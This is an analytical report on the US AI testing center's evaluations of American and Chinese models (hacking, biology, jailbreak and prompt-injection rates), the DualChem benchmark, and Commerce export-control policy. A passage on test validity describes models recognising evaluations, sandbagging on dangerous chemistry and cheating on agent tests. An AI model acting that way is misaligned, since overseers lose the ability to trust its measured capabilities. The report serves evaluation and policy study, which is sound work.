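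Staffing does not settle the dispute. The staff losses of 2025 were spread across NIST, and the center was recruiting by December. But Chris Fall, who became the center's director in April 2026, resigned three months later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The vacancy might mean that the administration cared little about testing, or that it could not find a suitable person willing to take the job.

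The agreements are better evidence for Carson. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of president and the institute's new name. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Under Biden, xAI had stayed out of even the institute's consortium. A friendlier tone toward industry may have helped, though the models' growing abilities had also given every developer more reason to want government help. The center also won some support in Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the center into law.

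The center's published work gives Carvao more support. All three of its evaluations that the Wilson Center names are of Chinese models. These evaluations are useful, and the center worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on the one of Kimi K3, so cooperation with allies continued after the mission statement stopped mentioning it. But a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses also helps American companies sell their own models, while a report on an American model could embarrass one of the center's partners.

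NIST changed the consortium in a similar way in May 2026, removing "Safety" from its name and adding promoting the use of American AI to its goals. But NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which suggests that it had not simply abandoned safety.

Carson was therefore more accurate about the center's testing, and Carvao about its purpose. Lutnick kept the tests most relevant to mass harm and made them part of an effort to help American companies win. These two aims conflict only when a test result reflects badly on an American model, which is also when the public most needs an honest tester.

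### Industry's point of contact

A single point of contact makes cooperation easier for a company. Its lawyers can negotiate one agreement, its security staff can approve one way of sharing an unreleased model, and its engineers can get to know the people who will test the model by attacking it. The company also benefits because the center looks for problems the company would want to fix anyway, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

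The same relationship gives the company leverage. Suppose the center found, shortly before a launch, that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and the company disagreed. If it published a blunt report, the center might lose early access to the company's next model, and other developers would notice. Even without a threat, the staff might soften the report because they sincerely believed that keeping their access would prevent more harm than one harsh finding.

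The center's duty to oppose foreign regulation conflicts with its testing work even if access is secure. If the center published evidence that an American model was dangerous, European officials could cite it to defend rules that the center is supposed to resist.

Private firms also help the center make its tests. Scale, which published the chemistry benchmark, sells data and testing services to AI developers. A small government office needs such outside expertise, but it also needs enough expertise of its own to notice when a contractor's test is too easy on the contractor's customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) criticizes safety claims for still relying entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong because the center also runs tests, but companies decide whether to submit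 to those too.

Commerce could reduce these conflicts with two small changes. The International Trade Administration, which already promotes American firms abroad, could take over the arguments with foreign regulators from the center. The center could also write into each agreement what it will publish and when, so that a company could not treat an unfavorable report as a breach of trust. The Secretary would still supervise both the testers and the promoters, and companies could still refuse to sign an agreement.

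## What the center's model tests measured and found, 2024 to 2026

Between November 2024 and September 2026, the center published eight evaluations of particular models. The first two covered American models that their developers let it test before release. The other six covered Chinese open-weight models, most of which the center could run on its own servers.

| Published | Model tested | Subjects | Main comparison |
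|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2024, with UK | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview |
| Dec. 2024, with UK | OpenAI o1 | Biology, hacking, software | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview |
| Sept. 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, political content, adoption | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
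| Dec. 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, agent security, safeguards | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July 2026, with UK | Kimi K3 | Hacking | Strongest US models, GLM-5.2 |
| Sept. 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Other open-weight models |

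Since 2024 the center has published the scores of American models only to compare them with Chinese ones. It kept publishing on Chinese models after a halt in publication in June 2026.

### A short look before release

In the autumn of 2024, the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Britain's AI Safety Institute. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the testers used agent tasks and red-teaming and examined how well the safeguards worked. A month later the two institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 that did not cover safeguards. They compared o1 with the released Claude, among other models, so the o1 report has figures for both.

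Most of the hacking tests were agent tests, in which software gives the model a task and some tools, runs each command the model writes, and sends back the output until the model finishes or runs out of turns. In the American half of the test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, with up to 100 messages per attempt. An exercise counted as solved if any of the ten attempts worked. This rule is fair for hacking because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has succeeded and try again if it hasn't. Specialists from the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency also read the transcripts and judged how realistic the exercises were.

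o1 solved 18 of the 40 exercises (45 percent). Claude and o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 14 each (35 percent). The standard errors are about 8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Comparing the models exercise by exercise is more informative. o1 solved everything that any other model solved, so it beat Claude on four exercises and lost on none. If the two were equally good, all four would go to the same model about one time in eight. This is weak evidence that o1 was better.

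The British testers used 47 exercises, 32 of them private, and Claude scored higher than o1. On tasks meant for a technical person with little knowledge of security, o1 solved 79 percent and Claude 90 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On harder tasks, meant for someone with one to three years in the job, the joint report has o1 at 46 percent in the summary and 36 percent in the results. Only the first figure is possible, because there were 13 such tasks, and four successes would be 31 percent and five would be 38. Someone probably copied the 36 from the line for a subset of tasks, where it also appears.

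In biology, the American testers used five sets of multiple-choice questions on practical research. o1 did worse than human experts on four sets and about as well on the fifth, which tested reading tables. Small changes in method changed its scores. o1 matched the experts on DNA cloning when the testers asked it each question 20 times and took its most common answer. Its scores generally fell when they removed the answer choices from some questions about DNA sequences, though many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

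The testers scored the models on nine machine learning engineering tasks, using a scale on which the unimproved starting program was 0 percent and the best human result was 100 percent. o1 averaged 48 percent, and the best comparison model averaged 49 percent.

The testers had o1 for only a limited period, and the early version they received had trouble using tools. Staff used a practice set to correct their prompts, ran the full tests, corrected the remaining faults and ran everything again. These repeated corrections suggest that another month would have raised the scores. The testers also spent far less on computing than a human would have cost for the same tasks, so a determined user could probably get more out of the model. However, the testers had an advantage over ordinary users because their version lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one.

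OpenAI saw the first findings before it released o1 on December 5. The report became public on December 18, according to UK AISI. Both institutes warned against taking the results as a sign that the model was safe or ready for release. The warning was correct, and it left the release decision entirely to OpenAI.

### Choosing a yardstick for DeepSeek

The September 2025 study of DeepSeek was broader. It tested three Chinese models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the center had built with universities and other agencies. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Secretary Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek is "trailing far behind".

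The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompting method meant to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to be hijacked by an attacker through prompt injection.

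One objection is that the center compared models that anyone can download with closed models that run only on their developers' servers. A company that wants to keep its data on its own machines cannot choose GPT-5. The fairer rival for that buyer is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which the center also tested. CAISI later listed the scores when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

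| Benchmark (percent solved) | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
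| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight. The best reply is that the center set out to compare the two countries' frontiers, and the best model is the right one to use for that, regardless of who hosts it. The center also included gpt-oss, so readers can make the other comparison themselves. This defends the study well but does little to defend Lutnick's summary. DeepSeek did trail both American models in hacking, but on MMLU-Pro it was less than a point behind GPT-5.

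Another objection is that the study combined capability, security and politics into one verdict. Whether a model can fix a software bug is unrelated to whether it repeats the Chinese Communist Party's account of history, and a reader who sees both under "shortcomings" may assume that a censored model is also weak or unsafe. The center's defense is that it reported each subject separately, that a government buyer cares about all of them, and that Trump's Action Plan had directed it to look for foreign influence. This defense is mostly convincing for security but less so for the political test, which found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. The center gave American models the same test, but it covered only Chinese narratives, so it could not show whether American models have slants of their own.

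NIST's announcement also relied on ratios. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5, and the difference matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

The Kimi K2 evaluation, published that December, handled the politics better by reporting a rate for each language. The model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and showed little sign of them in Spanish or Arabic. A single average would have hidden how rarely an English-speaking user would notice them. The summary of the capability results was less careful. The center called Kimi K2 only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That is fair for mathematics, where Kimi K2 gained about 7 points on each test. In hacking, it did no better on Cybench but scored 50.5 percent on CVE-Bench,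 compared with 36.7 percent for DeepSeek V3.1.

### One scale for unlike models

A list of benchmark scores does not tell an official how far behind China is. In 2026 the center began to combine its benchmarks into one number, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

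chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. The center converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and V4 Pro at 800. A gap of 460 points means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so the center put the Chinese lag at eight months.

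DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of two months. The center's estimate is more believable because the center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 60. V4 Pro's training may have included material close to the public problems, or PortBench may be harder in a way that favors Claude. One private test is not enough to tell which, but GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, showed a similar pattern two months later. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while the center found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

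An overall average can hide differences between a model's abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, but its hacking ability matched that of one released only four months earlier, so officials worried about cyberattacks would be wrong to rely on the overall figure. Some of the tests also no longer separate good models. On the three mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 and the four models compared with it all scored at least 95 percent.

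The V4 Pro report is also the best evidence that the center will publish results that favor a Chinese company. In 2025 NIST announced that an American model did comparable work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model. In 2026 the center looked for American models that did about as well as V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

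### Hacking tests and safeguards in 2026

For its 2026 capability tests, the center got versions of American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are separate programs that monitor a conversation and block parts of it. The models could still refuse requests, as they had been trained to do. The center's access was better than an ordinary customer's, and it made the hacking scores more meaningful because a low score was less likely to result from refusals rather than a lack of skill.

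The main test was ExploitBench, made at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the engine to taking control of it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent, Opus 4.8 38 percent and GLM-5.2 21 percent. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so the center's report, which was about a Chinese model, also gave the public an outside measurement of an American model that few people could use.

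*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, a score of 32 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, full control, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it on an average of 20. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in the same assessment, about 3 points more than the center had given it earlier that month. The standard error on the earlier score was 0.9 points, so the setup had probably changed.

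The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. This shows that it can succeed but gives only a very rough estimate of how often, since the true rate could be under 1 percent or over 40 percent. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. The results support the institutes' conclusion that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks if someone gave it initial access, but not a much broader claim.

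The safeguard results depended on how openly malicious the request was. GLM-5.2 refused most of the center's 30 requests that stated a harmful purpose, but it did not refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no harmful purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the hacking tests either. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than American models and less often than the other Chinese models. The center graded answers on completeness, not accuracy, so a model that gave full but wrong answers would still have looked dangerous.

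GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek had. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. Attacks that the center's software tailored to each model succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models, but later than against the other open-weight models.

These comparisons are slightly uneven because CAISI tested the American models as customers get them, with their external safeguards on, but tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights on its own servers. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The choice is still defensible because anyone can download the weights and run them the same way. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so any refusal rate for an open-weight model is optimistic.

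In September the center assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never got past Claude's. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The finding may well be right, but a government tester like the center ought to check such findings because it has no product to sell.

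### DualChem and its margin of error

The center also helped Scale AI build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions for others to use in testing models, which Scale AI published in October 2026. The two work together under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory and a company do joint research. When they announced the agreement in February 2025, Scale AI expected the tests to cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and to let developers test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. DualChem, the first benchmark, came out 20 months later. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

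DualChem's questions cover tasks such as designing and synthesizing molecules, and could come from either a drug company or a poisoner. Earlier chemistry tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to spot. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right. The best got about 67 percent. The models disagreed with experts about which questions were most dangerous, and even when a model recognized that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Scale had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

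How precise is the 67 percent? If the 600 questions were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error would be:

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, each way, so it runs from about 63 to 71 percent. A model that scores 50 percent is therefore clearly worse than the best one, but a model that scores 65 percent may not be. A question-by-question comparison could better distinguish the 65 percent model from the best one, as it did with o1 and Claude.

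The interval measures only how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. NIST's guidance on statistics, as summarized by Executive Gov, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population those questions represent. The calculation above is for the wider population, and it assumes that the questions are independent. If the 600 questions were 120 groups of five near-duplicates, the margin would be about 8 points instead of 4.

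Picking the highest scorer among 30 models adds another error, because the top score is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. If all 30 models were equally able and their luck were independent, the best score would on average be almost 4 points too high. The real effect is probably smaller, because the models differ in ability and face the same questions.

More questions would shrink the margin but would not fix a badly run test. Suppose poor prompts lowered the best model's score by 8 points. Its real accuracy would be 75 percent, outside the interval, and a test with 6,000 questions would give a narrower interval around the same wrong number. An error of this size is realistic. In its work on GLM-5.2, the center found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt format that Z.ai recommended. Results also depend on how much computing an agent may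 use. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits changes both an agent's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to advance.

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. It might look less capable than it is by giving deliberately weak answers about dangerous chemistry, or by answering more cautiously than it would in an ordinary conversation. Cheating on agent tests, which the center has written about, makes a model look more capable than it is. The formula does not account for any of these problems, but testers can look for them by disguising the test, reading transcripts and checking whether a little extra training produces a sudden jump in the score.

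A test could measure a model's accuracy perfectly and still not measure how dangerous the model is. NIST calls this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to make claims about. Scale wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, but DualChem does not involve any novices. A beginner might get little from answers that are right two times in three, because he could not tell which ones were wrong. He might also get a great deal, if he could test the answers at the bench or if the model happened to know the hard step. Finding out requires a trial in which some people work with the model and others work without it. In November the center released draft guidance on such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In 2024 the institutes had said that without this kind of study they could not tell what o1's biology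 scores meant for real-world risk.

### Keeping the questions secret

Scale has held back DualChem's data to keep the questions out of training sets. This protects the questions best before anyone uses the test, because testing a closed model normally means sending them to its developer.

NIST has a more secure arrangement in a program the center does not run. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division started this program, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in an environment closed to outsiders, using data that is new to the models. NIST supplies the same data, metrics and scoring to everyone, according to the program's road map (NIST, 2026). The program applies the method of NIST's face recognition tests to newer models.

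The program's first three tasks have little to do with frontier risks. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), they test how well models that handle both pictures and text can analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The same design could be used to test for dangerous abilities, and it would suit open-weight models very well. But OpenAI or Anthropic would have to put its weights on a government computer, or NIST would have to trust a sealed machine on the company's premises. Both companies would want a strong reason to agree to either arrangement.

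Keeping test questions secret also cannot fix the weaknesses that matter most to frontier testers. The questions can still be bad, and a model can recognize that it is being tested even if it has never seen them before.

### Beside the British institute

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has a much larger budget than the center and publishes more, on a wider range of subjects. From March to May 2025, while the American institute's survival was uncertain, the British institute explained its approach to misuse and loss of control, named 20 research grant winners and published a research agenda. Within about a week around the start of July 2026, it published the study on computing limits, a joint statement with Germany, and a case study of its engineers using frontier models to look for security mistakes in their own research platform.

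NIST's news list for the center has about 20 entries going back to November 2024, many of them guidelines, drafts or agreements. The list omits at least the Kimi K2 evaluation. The center did the most testing in July 2026, when it finished evaluating GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 within weeks of their release. That speed is valuable because an evaluation of a frontier model is much less useful six months late.

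The center's reports vary a good deal in depth. The o1 report runs to more than 30 pages and lists the result of every American hacking exercise. The GLM-5.2 report has 21 pages and explains the setup well enough for another laboratory to repeat much of the evaluation, apart from the private tests. The Kimi K2 evaluation is little more than a table and a chart.

The larger difference is in what the two institutes study. The center mostly measures how good a model is, how far behind it is, and how easily someone can misuse it. The British institute does this too, but it also studies why tests go wrong and what to do if a model escapes control. The center's published evaluations since 2025 do not address whether a model would deceive the people supervising it, a topic Lutnick had dropped from its list of duties. The British research is more useful for deciding how far to trust either country's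 scores, though a buyer choosing between two models would probably get more from the American reports.

The center does not publish what it finds in confidential work with American companies, so its reports give an incomplete picture of its work. OpenAI has described some of this work, in which both institutes took part, including joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse and tests of whole products for security flaws. OpenAI says the collaboration led to real improvements in security. This suggests that the center is more useful to developers than its reports alone indicate. But OpenAI chose the examples, so they are poor evidence of how often the testers found problems the company did not want to fix.

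## Controlling and promoting the same industry, 1979 to 2026

The center cannot block sales, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, can. BIS decides whether American AI chips may go to China and can fine a company that ships them without permission. The Secretary of Commerce oversees both agencies and also helps American companies sell abroad. The department therefore has a dual mandate, a duty both to promote and to restrain the same industry, and critics say that promotion usually takes priority. If they are right about chips, outsiders have less reason to trust the department's tests of American models.

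### How an export license works

BIS keeps a list of "dual-use" products and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it. BIS can also refuse a license for an unlisted item if the buyer is a military user or is known to help spread weapons. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California also counts as exporting it to China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) reports that in 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 license applications to share technology with foreign nationals in the United States, about 44 percent of them for Chinese nationals.

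The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the legal basis for these controls, but Congress repeatedly let it lapse. From 1994 to 2018, apart from one ten-month renewal, presidents kept the controls alive with emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced the old law and has no expiration date. It also requires the government to consider how a proposed export would affect the American defense industry and whether foreign interests own the buyer. The steps for reviewing an application come from a 1995 executive order and survived the change of law:

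1. Within nine days of registering an application, Commerce must approve it, move to deny it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments.
2. The State, Defense and Energy departments may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
3. If they disagree, an official chosen by the Secretary of Commerce chairs a committee of the departments and decides the case within 14 days.
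4. A department that dislikes the decision has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11 days.
5. The head of a department that loses there has five days to appeal to a board of the four secretaries, which also votes within 11 days.
6. Any member of the board may then appeal to the president.

The departments are supposed to finish within 90 days, although some requests for information pause that deadline and the president has none. If BIS denies the license, it must give its legal reasons and describe changes that might lead it to reconsider. The exporter can appeal, for example by showing that the buyer could easily get a comparable product from a foreign supplier. In that case, the denial would make an American company lose the sale without keeping such a product from the buyer. The 2018 act exempts licensing from most ordinary judicial review.

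Commerce cannot approve whatever it likes, because the other departments can outvote it. But they can appeal only decisions on applications, so the process helps them much less when Commerce is slow to write a new rule or restrict a suspicious company.

BIS can enforce its rules with heavy penalties. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the illegal sale, and a criminal conviction can bring 20 years in prison. But BIS has had trouble keeping up with its work. It processed 55 percent more applications in 2018 than in 2010, partly because the Obama administration had moved less sensitive military items onto its list. In early 2020 it had export control officers in only seven foreign countries. Its budget for fiscal 2025 was about $191 million, less than Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took in each day.

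### Proposals to take licensing away from Commerce

People worried about this arrangement long before AI. In the early 1980s Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, proposed moving export licensing to a new independent Office of Strategic Trade, because he thought a department devoted to trade would not restrain it. Congress left licensing at Commerce, but in 1985 the Reagan administration separated it from the International Trade Administration, which promotes exports. The licensing office later became BIS. Licensing and export promotion have had separate staffs since 1985, but both still report to the same Secretary.

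In 2010 the Obama administration went further and proposed an independent licensing agency, with the heads of the existing departments as its board. The proposal was meant to fix fragmented licensing and had little to do with promotion. Commerce licensed dual-use goods, State licensed weapons and the Treasury handled sanctions, and no agency knew how many licenses the government had granted in total. One office sometimes approved an export that another had denied to the same company for the same destination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. Creating the agency required a new law, but the administration never gave Congress a specific proposal. It concentrated on revising the two main lists of controlled goods, which it could mostly do without Congress.

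Some evidence also supported Garn's worry. Congressional Research Service (2021) found that BIS dropped many license requirements for technology going to China, partly because the technology had become widely available and partly because companies wanted the business. Only the second reason suggests industry capture, but the two are hard to separate because a company lobbying for a sale will argue that the buyer can get the product elsewhere.

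### Chip limits and the chips built to fit them

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It needed a limit that exporters and customs officers could check, so it used the chip's speed. BIS now calls its main measure total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The export rules score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations by the number of bits, which gives the H200 about 15,800. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower connections and almost the same processing speed. BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping the connection test, and Nvidia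 then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,400 | Allowed until April 2025, then licensed from that summer |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Licensed case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Not allowed |

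The H800 sales were legal, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used those chips to train the model that made it famous. BIS had measured chips by their usefulness for training. Nvidia's H20 is slow at training, but it moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which matters more when a model is answering questions.

The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was much broader. It sorted countries into close allies with easy access to chips, adversaries with almost none, and a large middle group with quotas. It would also have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies and foreign governments objected, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, so for 18 months exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

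In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) observe that Commerce defended the withdrawal by citing burdens on American industry and damage to diplomacy, without discussing the weapons risks that the rule was meant to reduce. They blame the rule itself, because the government had never said exactly what use of AI it was trying to prevent, so nobody had to show that the danger had changed before relaxing the limits. This explains well why the policy has been so unstable, though a clearer aim would not have made the quotas popular.

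### A share of the sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and in July the administration said it would grant one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology without having access to the best of it. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December Trump approved sales of the far more powerful H200 to selected Chinese customers, this time for 25 percent of the revenue.

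BIS wrote the H200 policy into its rules in January 2026. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and sales to China may not exceed half of sales to American customers. The government can collect its share as an import tariff when the chips enter the country for testing, which matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for considering a license.

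The conditions may well limit the damage to national security, but the payments are hard to defend. Giving the Treasury a quarter of the price does not make it safer to sell a dangerous chip to China, and there is no reason to require a license for a chip that is not dangerous. The payments also give the government a financial interest in approving sales, since every $1 billion of H200 sales would bring in $250 million, more than BIS's budget for fiscal 2025.

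### Megaspeed and the remote-access rule

Export rules covered shipping a chip to China more clearly than renting a Chinese company the use of a chip in a Malaysian data center. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented out computing power this way, and American officials also suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

In November 2026 a cabinet dispute over the Megaspeed case became public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. "Commerce has the pen," he added (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Unnamed sources told Axios that Trump had approved action on chip sales to China three times while Lutnick stalled.

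Bessent's point was that only Commerce had the power to act (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). This overstates Commerce's formal authority, since BIS's regulations let a committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury add a company to the list by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the listings, so it has plenty of opportunity to delay them.

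Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. A listing would still have been useful because it would have bound every supplier, not only Nvidia. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, the reason for the delay was diplomatic. The State Department, which has no duty to sell chips, might have been expected to share that concern, but it wanted the listing. The case shows that Commerce can delay a restriction that other departments want, but it is weaker evidence that Commerce did so to promote exports.

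The administration issued a rule on remote access within days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually announce that someone else wrote their regulations. Lutnick's department may have wanted to share the credit or avoid the blame, but either way it no longer had sole control over writing its rules.

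The rule took effect on November 19. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s:

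12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

DeepSeek reports that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same score. A customer with 760 of them would need about five months to repeat it. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover a serious AI laboratory but not most ordinary businesses. Data centers linked to share work count as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a single network among several buildings. It might be able to avoid it by renting from several unconnected data centers, but training would be slower and less convenient.

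Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion more likely than in most countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are mostly exempt, though exporters must report the sales. American companies are easier for BIS to investigate, so the exemption makes sense as security policy. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets.

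### What Congress may take out of Commerce's hands

Congress has grown impatient with the department's discretion. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senate bills would have Commerce track chips, press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and let Congress review licenses for selling advanced chips to China. That review would somewhat resemble the advance notice Congress already gets of large arms sales.

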